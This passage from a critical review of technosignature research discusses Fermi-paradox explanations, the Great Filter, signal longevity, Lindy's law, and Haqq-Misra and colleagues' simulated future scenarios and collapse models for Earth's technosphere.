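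Mullan and Haqq-Misra count this in favor of the sustainability solution. However, the calculation does not show how growth ends. They also plot a curve that fits the historical data adequately, levels off at about three and a half times 2015 power use, and never comes near the heat limit. A civilization on that path would not collapse, and it could still send out ships.

### Settling the galaxy slowly

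Mullan had coauthored an objection to the sustainability solution four years earlier. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* that the solution confuses population growth within a civilization with the spread of settlements between stars. Their example is a civilization whose ships travel at 30 kilometers per second, about as fast as existing interplanetary probes, and have a range of about 33 light-years. Each settled system launches one ship every 10,000 years, and the technology never improves.

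Stars drift past one another at similar speeds, so new stars keep coming within reach of every colony. By this estimate, the civilization would fill the galaxy in 100 million to a billion years, at most a tenth of the galaxy's age. Launching one ship every 10,000 years does not require a growing population, and a stable civilization would be in a good position to keep doing it. The sustainability solution can explain the silence only if every long-lived civilization, and every one of its colonies, refrains from such launches for its entire history. Wright and colleagues call this kind of assumption the "monocultural fallacy".

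This objection seriously weakens the sustainability solution, which can't explain the silence on its own unless civilizations are few, and in that case their rarity explains most of it. The 2018 paper doesn't resolve the problem. It cites an older estimate that slow growers might need 10 billion years to fill the galaxy, but Mullan and Wright had already rejected that estimate because it treated the stars as fixed. The objection also has a weakness, because it assumes that colonies usually succeed and keep launching ships for hundreds of millions of years, which is untested since nobody has yet founded a colony.

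### The Great Filter

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson argued that the lack of evidence for extraterrestrial civilizations has implications for humanity's future. Many steps separate lifeless matter from a civilization spread across the galaxy. Since no civilization appears to have completed them all, at least one must be extremely improbable, and Hanson called this the Great Filter. Humanity may have already passed it by luck, perhaps because life hardly ever starts, but if the filter is still ahead, humanity will probably fail to pass it.

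Finding life elsewhere would therefore be bad news, and finding more advanced life would be worse, because it would show that more of the early steps are easy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2008 that he hoped Mars would be sterile: "Dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit."

Hanson and Bostrom both assume that some civilization would have settled the galaxy if it could, an assumption Haqq-Misra and Baum dispute. In *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter*, Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman (2020) propose a test that does not need this assumption because it looks for civilizations on their own planets. Astronomers would measure the fraction of habitable planets that have life, and the fraction of those with life that also have detectable technology. If both are large, the hardest step is probably behind us. If life is common but technology is absent, a filter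 in our future becomes more likely.

In a simple illustration, three hypotheses start out equally probable: life rarely starts, life rarely leads to technology, and technology rarely lasts. Finding that life is common but detecting no technology would eliminate the first. The other two predict that result equally well, so the probability that technology rarely lasts would rise only from 1/3 to 1/2. Humanity might already have passed the filter, at the origin of complex cells or of intelligence.

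All three hypotheses predict that a survey will find no technology, so the discovery of life accounts for the whole change. The search for technology starts to matter when there is a fourth hypothesis, that technology often arises and lasts. This table starts with all four at 25 percent:

| Hypothesis | After finding common life | If a search certain to detect technology also finds none | If a search with a 10% chance of detecting it finds none |
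|---|---|---|---|
| Life rarely starts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Life rarely leads to technology | 33% | 50% | 34% |
| Technology rarely lasts | 33% | 50% | 34% |
| Technology often arises and lasts | 33% | 0% | 31% |

Finding nothing barely changes estimates of how long technological civilizations last if the search would probably have missed their technology anyway. Many realistic searches would have this limitation, since even the planned Habitable Worlds Observatory could detect pollution at Earth's present level only on planets around the nearest few stars.

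The examples in the 2020 paper show that a failed search for technology is much more informative if life has been found first. If 60 planets all have life and none has detectable technology, then at 95 percent confidence no more than about 5 percent of planets with life have detectable technology. For a survey of 60 planets that finds neither life nor technology, Haqq-Misra and colleagues give an upper limit of 64 percent, but they assume that three of the planets, or 5 percent, have life. That 5 percent is only the upper limit implied by finding no life. If none of the planets has life, the survey provides no information about how often life leads to technology.

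By one estimate, astronomers would need to examine about 100 habitable planets to show that life is common and technology is rare. That is four times as many as the Habitable Worlds Observatory is likely to examine.

Undetectable technology is a bigger problem for the test than small samples. Mullan and Haqq-Misra point out that a civilization could match the reflectivity of its solar panels to its planet's surface and barely change the planet's spectrum. If the civilizations that last are mostly sustainable, and sustainable ones are mostly hard to detect, astronomers would find plenty of life and no technology even though technology usually lasts. They might then wrongly conclude that the filter lies ahead. The 2020 paper acknowledges that technology could be common but unrecognizable.

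### Why a detected technosignature would probably be long-lived

Even if most civilizations are short-lived, those that astronomers detect may be long-lived. In *Contact Inequality*, Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020) compare civilizations to trees in an old forest. Trees that reach 1,000 years might be only 1 percent of all the trees that ever grow, but 10 percent of those standing on any given day, because they stand longer than the others. If civilizations start at random times, the chance that one is detectable now is likewise proportional to its lifetime.

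If 99 civilizations last 200 years each and one lasts 10 million years, the 99 are detectable for a total of 19,800 years, and the long-lived one accounts for 99.8 percent of all detectable time. Such long-lived civilizations could be as rare as one in 50,000 and still account for half.

Kipping and colleagues instead assume an exponential distribution of lifetimes, in which a civilization has the same chance of ending in each year it survives. Weighting civilizations by lifetime then doubles the mean lifetime. They also find that the first civilization humans detect will probably be older than ours if the average lifetime could plausibly exceed about 2.7 times our present age. That threshold is less than 300 years, counting our age from the first radio broadcasts. The result would reverse if civilizations became so much harder to detect as they aged that longer-lived ones were less likely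 to be detected overall.

Balbi and Ćirković (2021) argue in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* that the number of signatures that must exist for one to be detectable today is inversely proportional to how long each lasts, so a few very durable ones are enough. Durable signatures may not require durable civilizations, since a young civilization could build something that lasts a million years and then die out.

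Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022), in *The Case for Technosignatures*, add that technology can spread as well as outlast its makers. Humans have already put machines on Mars. There could therefore be more places with technology than places where a technological species evolved.

This reasoning holds only if some signatures last a very long time. If every civilization ended within 200 years and left nothing behind, weighting by lifetime could not lead to the detection of a long-lived signature.

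### Lindy's law

Lindy's law is the observation that the longer a technology has been in use, the longer it will probably stay in use. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, apply it to signals that need energy and upkeep. They show that it makes the lifetimes of signals follow a power law:

$$p(L) \propto L^{-a}$$

The larger a is, the rarer long lifetimes are. Because the chance of detecting a signal is proportional to L, the lifetimes of *detected* signals follow L times L⁻ᵃ, or L¹⁻ᵃ. The range from 1,000 to 10,000 years is ten times as wide as the range from 100 to 1,000 years, so it has 10²⁻ᵃ times as many detections. That is ten times as many if a is 1, the same number if a is 2, and a tenth as many if a is 3.

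When a is above 2, 95 percent of detected signals last less than approximately

$$L_{95} \approx 20^{1/(a-2)} \, L_{min}$$

where L_min is the shortest possible lifetime. Balbi and Grimaldi set this to one year. The limit is then 20 years for a = 3 and lower still for larger values, which is why they conclude that detected signals would last much less than 100 years. If the shortest lifetime were 100 years instead, the limit for a = 3 would be 2,000 years.

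The choice of a matters even more, and Lindy's law is compatible with more than one value. The law is usually stated as the rule that a technology can expect to last as long again as it has already lasted. This makes a equal to 3 if "expect" refers to the average, but 2 if it refers to the median, so that half of all technologies last at least as long again. With a equal to 2 and the paper's maximum lifetime of a billion years, the 95 percent limit is about 350 million years. Balbi and Grimaldi mention that the median version allows smaller values of a, but their main result depends on the average.

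If most signals are short-lived, an enormous number must have appeared for one to be detectable today. For a of 2 or more, Balbi and Grimaldi calculate that this would take about 10 billion signals over the galaxy's history, or one per year, which is close to the rate at which stars form. For the same number of signals, a detection would be more than 20 million times as likely at a = 1 as at a = 3. Finding a signal would therefore be evidence that long lifetimes are not so rare.

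### Technology that changes too fast to detect

A civilization might survive but stop producing anything that astronomers can recognize. In July 2026 the radio astronomer Michael Garrett proposed a simple model of this. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, assumes that a civilization's level of technology, K, grows exponentially at a rate α. Below K_min its signals are too weak to detect, and above K_max they use methods that our instruments cannot pick up. It is detectable for a time

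$$\tau_d = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{K_{max}}{K_{min}}$$

Garrett sets K_max at a million times K_min, so the detectable phase lasts about 20 doublings. If technology doubles every 25 years, his figure for the late twentieth century, the phase lasts 500 years. If it doubles every 5 years, his figure for the early AI era, the phase lasts 100 years. Growth driven by superintelligent AI would shorten it to less than 20 years.

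Earth's radio emissions are his main example. From about 1930 to 1990, a few powerful transmitters broadcast narrowband signals, the kind most searches still look for. Since then, people have switched to many weaker, broadband devices.

Nobody can measure K, and the factor of a million is a guess, although the result depends on it only logarithmically. The upper limit is harder to defend. It makes sense for radio, but a civilization that uses more energy gives off more waste heat, which makes it easier to detect in infrared light. Garrett accepts this and recommends searching for waste heat and other persistent signatures.

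A civilization that stopped advancing between the two limits would stay detectable for as long as it lasted. Garrett notes that surveys will favor slowly advancing civilizations for the same reason they favor long-lived ones. The slow-growing civilizations that Haqq-Misra and Baum describe would then be among the easier ones to find, provided they produce a signal.

### What survives without upkeep

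If civilizations are brief, the best remaining hope is something that outlasts them unattended. Lacki (2026), in *Dust to Dust*, finds that large structures are surprisingly poor candidates. The collectors in a Dyson sphere's swarm need steering to avoid one another. Once the steering stops, the gravity of planets or a companion star eventually pushes their orbits across each other. Near a Sun-like star with a planet like Jupiter, this takes on the order of 150,000 years. The time until a typical collector is hit is then roughly

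$$t_{coll} \sim \frac{t_{orb}}{F} \times \frac{\text{thickness of swarm}}{\text{radius of swarm}}$$

where t_orb is the orbital period and F is the fraction of the sky around the star that the collectors cover. For a complete swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun, that is a year or less. Fragments then smash into other collectors and grind the whole swarm to dust. A sparse swarm, built only to block a little starlight as a beacon, might last about a million years. That is brief for a galaxy, but 5,000 times as long as a 200-year civilization, so such relics would account for half of all detectable time even if only one civilization in 5,000 built one.

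Relics drifting between the planets could last as long as wreckage on the Moon, but they are hard to spot. The Rubin Observatory in Chile could detect a flat, non-spinning mirror of 100 square centimeters as far away as the Sun if it reflected sunlight toward Earth. The chance that it would do so at any given moment is about five in a million.

The most durable relic may be the dust from a destroyed swarm. Starlight pushes micron-sized grains out of their star system before further collisions can destroy them. Some could settle on the Moon, where Lacki suggests a few might remain recognizable for billions of years. Someone would still have to find such a grain and show that it was manufactured.

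## Scenarios and simulations of Earth's next thousand years

Haqq-Misra has also described possible futures for Earth and asked which of them a distant astronomer could detect. Technosignature researchers had usually imagined such futures by extending a single trend. In 1964, for example, the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev assumed that energy use would keep growing by 1 percent a year. He sorted civilizations by whether they used the energy available to a planet (Type I), a star (Type II) or a galaxy (Type III).

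Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) instead used methods from futures studies, a field that helps governments and companies plan for several possible futures at once. Their paper is the first of four with the main title *Projections of Earth's technosphere*.

### Building ten futures

The researchers began with three questions about society: whether most resources are scarce or unlimited, whether one person, a few, everyone or nobody rules, and whether society is hierarchical. The answers combine in 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 ways. Five more questions, including how much technology overlaps with the living world and whether anyone plans its development, have answers that combine in 360 ways. Together, the two sets make 5,760 possible futures.

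The researchers judged that most of these contradict themselves. They scored pairs of answers from 0 to 3 for consistency and dropped the low-scoring ones. For example, rule by one person does not fit a society without hierarchy. Anthropic's language model Claude drafted arguments for and against each pair, and the researchers corrected its mistakes and made the decisions. This left three kinds of society and eleven kinds of technology, which make 33 combinations. The team rejected 17 of these because their underlying values seemed to clash, and merged the other 16 into ten because some of the technologies were similar.

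Claude then drafted a description of each future, and the researchers revised it. They decided how many people live on each planet, and worked out how those people get food and protection and how much land this takes. Pollution, lighting and satellites follow from these choices. The researchers mostly estimated industrial pollution by averaging the ratios of population and urban land to today's levels. They assumed in every future that humans survive as a single species and that no aliens interfere.

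| Future | Description | Total population | Industrial pollution on Earth (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Brother is Watching | An autocrat rations scarce resources | 30 billion | 79 |
| Wild West | Fierce competition for scarce resources | 100 billion | 21 |
| Golden Age | Abundance and widely shared power | 10 billion | 3.4 |
| Living with the Land | Subsistence with simple tools | 400 million | 0.04 |
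| Transhumanism | Redesigned biosphere, habitable Mars | 40 billion | 0 |
| Sword of Damocles | Fragile, fully engineered planets | 200 billion | 210 |
| Restoration | Simple technology after a collapse | 4 billion | 0.5 |
| Ouroboros | Oligarchs, with repeated collapses | 30 billion | 7.8 |
| Deus Ex Machina | Sentient AI leaves Earth and expands | 200 trillion | 0 |
| Out of Eden | Pristine Earth, technology in space | 30 billion | 0 |

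Haqq-Misra and colleagues call these futures plausible but do not estimate how probable any of them is. They accept that another team following the same steps might describe different worlds. The consistency scores also left a narrower range of futures than a reader might expect from ten scenarios. In those that remain, scarcity always comes with hierarchy, and abundance always comes with shared power.

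The technosignatures vary widely among the futures. In Living with the Land, people discourage technology and use no radio, though a few old satellites still orbit Earth. The air has 290 parts per million of carbon dioxide, close to the 280 before agriculture. This civilization would be very hard to detect from another star.

In the opposite scenario, Sword of Damocles, microscopic machines regulate most living processes on Earth, and engineers have transformed Mars with artificial greenhouse gases. Carbon dioxide makes up 3 percent of Earth's air, so people put sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and prevent runaway warming. The air also contains about 200 times as much CFC-12 as it does today.

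In Deus Ex Machina, machines cover Mars and Venus but leave Earth's air as it was before farming. An astronomer who took only Earth's spectrum would find life but no technology. Earth's air is also in its pre-farming state in Transhumanism and Out of Eden. These scenarios show how astronomers could wrongly place the Great Filter ahead of us.

Some details of Deus Ex Machina are hard to believe. The machines travel faster than light, for which the paper cites a theoretical study in two dimensions. Their partial Dyson sphere supposedly captures a large fraction of the Sun's energy, yet the scenario's stated energy use is only about a billionth of the Sun's output.

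### More space or more energy

A civilization can grow by *exploration*, widening the region from which it can get resources, or by *exploitation*, using more energy within the same region. Kardashev's scale is usually read as tying the two together. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2025) separate them in the second paper, subtitled *Luminosity and mass as limits to growth*. They treat the scale as a ceiling on the starlight that a civilization can use within a region of radius R:

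$$E_{max} \approx 10^{13.4} \times R^{1.5}$$

Here E is in joules per year and R is in meters. A civilization running on starlight could approach this "luminosity limit" but never reach it, because some useful energy is always lost.

All ten futures fall far below the limit. Deus Ex Machina uses about 17,000 times as much energy as humanity does today, but the radius of its region is about 3 million times as large. Golden Age uses only a third more energy than today, with a radius 700,000 times as large. In the other six futures that expand beyond Earth, exploration also outpaces growth in energy use, and the two that stay on Earth use less energy than today. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis conclude that searches for civilizations at the limit may find none.

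This pattern partly reflects the study's assumptions. The radius measures how far people can reach, so a small settlement near Neptune counts as much as a large one. Energy use per person is fixed at 75 billion joules a year, about today's average, so total use can grow only with population. Haqq-Misra and his colleagues also suspect a bias, because every future keeps humans and Earth's biosphere alive, which rules out using up the planet first.

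The limit is also only a line fitted through two points, Type I and a hypothetical Type IV civilization that uses the energy of the whole observable universe. A complete Dyson sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun would exceed the limit by a factor of about 8,000 using only sunlight. The formula is useful for comparing futures on a chart, but it is not a physical law.

A civilization that consumed a star could get far more energy than one that only collected its light, because a star turns only a small part of its mass into light. The upper limit is the star's mass times the speed of light squared. Vidal has suggested that some known pairs of stars, in which a dense star pulls gas from its companion, might be living or technological systems, which he calls stellivores. Ordinary astrophysics already explains such pairs. To support Vidal's idea, astronomers would need evidence that something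 controls the flow of gas, or that a pair is steering toward its next star. None of the ten futures includes a civilization that consumes stars.

### Which futures could astronomers detect?

In the third paper, on observing strategies, Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis (2025) treat the ten futures as planets 33 light-years away. They propose starting with the planned Habitable Worlds Observatory and then using more specialized instruments on promising planets.

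| Step | Possible signature | Futures |
|---|---|---|
| Habitable Worlds Observatory | Carbon dioxide with nitrogen dioxide (NO2) | Big Brother, Wild West, Golden Age, Living with the Land, Sword of Damocles, Restoration, Ouroboros |
| Habitable Worlds Observatory | City lights | Big Brother, Transhumanism |
| Radio telescopes | Deliberate beacons | Big Brother, Transhumanism |
| LIFE | Carbon dioxide with CFC-11 and CFC-12 | Big Brother, Wild West, Golden Age, Sword of Damocles, Ouroboros |
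| LIFE | Carbon tetrafluoride as well | Sword of Damocles |
| LIFE | Nitrous oxide, methane and ammonia | Wild West, Ouroboros |
| Solar gravitational lens | Altered planetary surfaces | Big Brother, Transhumanism, Sword of Damocles, Deus Ex Machina, Out of Eden |

The first row lists seven futures, although the paper's abstract gives up to eight, perhaps including the city lights in Transhumanism. Even seven is a generous count, because Living with the Land and Restoration have less nitrogen oxide in their air than Earth has today, and nobody had calculated whether the observatory could detect even today's level. The other five have between 3 and 200 times today's amount. The simulated spectra also spread NO2 evenly through the atmosphere, which Haqq-Misra and colleagues acknowledge exaggerates the signal. Detecting the city lights depends on people still using sodium lamps in a thousand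 years, but many cities are already replacing them with LEDs.

LIFE, the Large Interferometer for Exoplanets, would combine infrared light from four 2-meter telescopes flying in formation so that the star's light waves cancel out, leaving the planet's own faint glow. It would cover wavelengths from about 4 to 18.5 microns, where CFCs and many other industrial gases absorb strongly. The simulations assume ten days of observation per planet. LIFE was still a concept awaiting approval in late 2025.

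For the radio step, Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculate that the Square Kilometre Array, a very large radio observatory, could take 8.5 minutes to detect a one-gigawatt beacon broadcasting in all directions. Their formula seems to leave out the factor of 4π that accounts for power spreading over a sphere. Including it increases the required time by a factor of about 158, to 22 hours. Detecting a beacon a hundred times as powerful would still take only about 8 seconds, because the time falls with the square of the power.

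The solar gravitational lens is much more speculative. The Sun's gravity bends light, so a telescope about 1,000 times as far from the Sun as Earth could use the Sun as a lens. An image 128 pixels across would take about three days. Each doubling of the width multiplies the time by 64, so 256 pixels would take half a year and 512 would take 33 years. Even the 128-pixel image might reveal the altered planets in Deus Ex Machina and Out of Eden, which none of the earlier steps would detect. For Living with the Land and Restoration, a probe sent to the planet may be the only convincing test.

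### Simulating collapse and recovery

All these observations assume that the civilization is active when astronomers look. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in the fourth paper, simulate how often each future would be active over 1,000 years. Each simulated civilization follows these rules:

1. It starts with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount each year.
2. It collapses if the stock runs out or if a random hazard strikes, which has a fixed chance of happening each year.
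3. It stays dormant for a set period.
4. It restarts with a fixed fraction of its original stock, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers ran each future 200 times, with small random changes to most of the inputs. They measured the *duty cycle*, the fraction of the period during which the civilization is technologically active. It ranges from 0.38 for Living with the Land to 1.00 for Golden Age and Out of Eden. Transhumanism avoids collapse in about two-thirds of runs, and the other seven futures collapse in every run. Universe Today wrote in a news account of the work, *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?*, that some types "appear to be doomed."

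The inputs largely determine these outcomes. Dividing each stock by the amount used per year shows how long it lasts:

| Future | First stock lasts (years) | Yearly chance of a hazard | Dormant period (years) | Each later stock lasts (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Brother is Watching | 333 | 0.3% | 40 | 50 |
| Wild West | 467 | 0.1% | 70 | 47 |
| Golden Age | Forever | 0 | None | None needed |
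| Living with the Land | 240 | 0 | 100 | 24 |
| Transhumanism | 25,000 | 0.05% | 20 | 20,000 |
| Sword of Damocles | 1,600 | 0.5% | 50 | 400 |
| Restoration | 267 | 0.1% | 60 | 53 |
| Ouroboros | 615 | 0 | 70 | 215 |
| Deus Ex Machina | 692 | 0 | 70 | 242 |
| Out of Eden | Forever | 0 | None | None needed |

Six futures run out of resources before year 1,000, so they inevitably collapse. Sword of Damocles has enough resources but only a 0.7 percent chance of avoiding a hazard for that long. Golden Age and Out of Eden use up no resources and face no hazards, so they cannot collapse.

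Living with the Land has no random hazards, so it is easy to work out by hand. It starts with 600 units and uses 2.5 a year, which lasts 240 years. After 100 dormant years it restarts with 60 units, which last 24 years, and then it collapses again. Six of these short active periods fit into the remaining time:

$$240 + 6 \times 24 = 384 \text{ active years out of } 1{,}000$$

This reproduces the published duty cycle of 0.38. The figure depends on the length of the simulation, because the long first period happens only once. Over 10,000 years, the same rules give a duty cycle of about 0.21.

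Blanco and colleagues state that they did not base their values for collapse and recovery on empirical observation. Some of their choices are odd. For example, Living with the Land uses resources faster than any other future, although the first paper describes it as a sustainable society with a stable population. That paper also suggests that every future except Big Brother could conceivably last for geological ages.

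Recovery times are also very uncertain. *how long until recovery after collapse*, part of an online literature review of societal collapse, offers only very rough estimates because the answer depends on how complex the society was, how much it lost and what counts as recovery.

The model also provides little evidence about governance. Golden Age, Transhumanism, Out of Eden, Restoration and Deus Ex Machina all combine abundance with shared power, but the last two collapse in every run because the researchers gave them limited stocks. Blanco and colleagues conclude that a civilization's fate is "less a matter of luck than of design," but this conclusion mostly reflects their inputs.

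When inputs are changed one at a time, the rate of resource use and the fraction recovered after a collapse usually have the largest effects, while hazards matter most in Sword of Damocles. Near certain thresholds, slightly slower resource use or slightly better recovery can greatly increase the duty cycle. Blanco and colleagues suggest that seed banks and stores of essential knowledge could improve recovery, and that recycling and renewable energy could slow depletion. They also suggest that reducing consumption may be at least as important as reducing existential hazards. That comparison is weak because every civilization in the model recovers from every hazard, whereas people worry about existential risks mainly because they could cause extinction.

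The paper lists several other limitations. In the model, technology grows by a fixed amount each year and cannot enlarge the stock of resources, as asteroid mining or fusion power might. The model leaves out settlement of other star systems, the possible effects of nonbiological intelligence on what a civilization emits, and the sensitivity of real telescopes. All its futures start from present-day Earth.

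### Gases that remain after a collapse

Blanco and colleagues multiply the duty cycle by the length of the period to get an *effective longevity*, which they propose as a replacement for L in the Drake equation. For Living with the Land, this is 384 years. Some gases would remain detectable for longer. NO2 disappears within hours or days, but CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of 55 years and CFC-12 of 140 years. Carbon tetrafluoride lasts for about 50,000 years. For a gas with lifetime T_gas, the researchers calculate the detectable time as

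$$L_{gas} = D \times T + \min\left[T_{gas}, \, (1-D) \times T\right]$$

where D is the duty cycle and T is the whole period. The second term adds the gas's lifetime, up to the total dormant time.

The formula adds a gas's lifetime only once, even if the civilization collapses many times. In the Big Brother scenario, the civilization collapses nearly ten times and stays dormant for about 40 years each time, or almost 400 years in total. The formula adds 55 years for CFC-11 and 140 for CFC-12, which gives detectability for roughly two-thirds and three-quarters of the period, respectively. But both gases last longer than 40 years, so they should remain through every dormant spell and be detectable almost all the time. For each collapse, the calculation should add the gas's lifetime or the length of the dormant spell, whichever is shorter.

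Some of a gas also remains after its atmospheric lifetime, which is the time it takes to fall to about 37 percent of its starting amount. The air in the Big Brother scenario has nearly 80 times as much CFC-11 as today's, so without new emissions the gas would take about 240 years to fall to the present level. Both corrections make intermittent civilizations easier to detect.

### Does intermittency explain the silence?

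Blanco and colleagues argue that intelligent life could be common and the galaxy still seem silent, because most civilizations are dormant much of the time. But this effect is small. Even at the lowest duty cycle, with a civilization active 38% of the time, its detectable time falls by a factor of only 2.6. Estimates of L, the length of time a civilization is detectable, vary far more. Frank Drake guessed 10,000 years, which is 50 times the lifetime of a 200-year civilization.

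The researchers also note that the chance of two civilizations being active at once is the product of their duty cycles, or about 0.14 if both are 0.38. But humanity is already active and searching, so only the other civilization's duty cycle matters here. The researchers combine low duty cycles with the short signal lifetimes that Balbi and Grimaldi derived from Lindy's law, and describe the chance of detection as "doubly diminished." This counts the same effect twice if signals are short-lived because civilizations collapse.

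Recovery after a collapse can make the silence harder to explain because it adds to the time a civilization is active. The Living with the Land scenario is active for 384 years, but would be active for only 240 if its first collapse were permanent. Intermittency reduces the number of detectable civilizations only in comparison with civilizations that stay active throughout. Reducing 100 continuously active civilizations to one would require an average duty cycle of 0.01, far below that of any of the ten futures.
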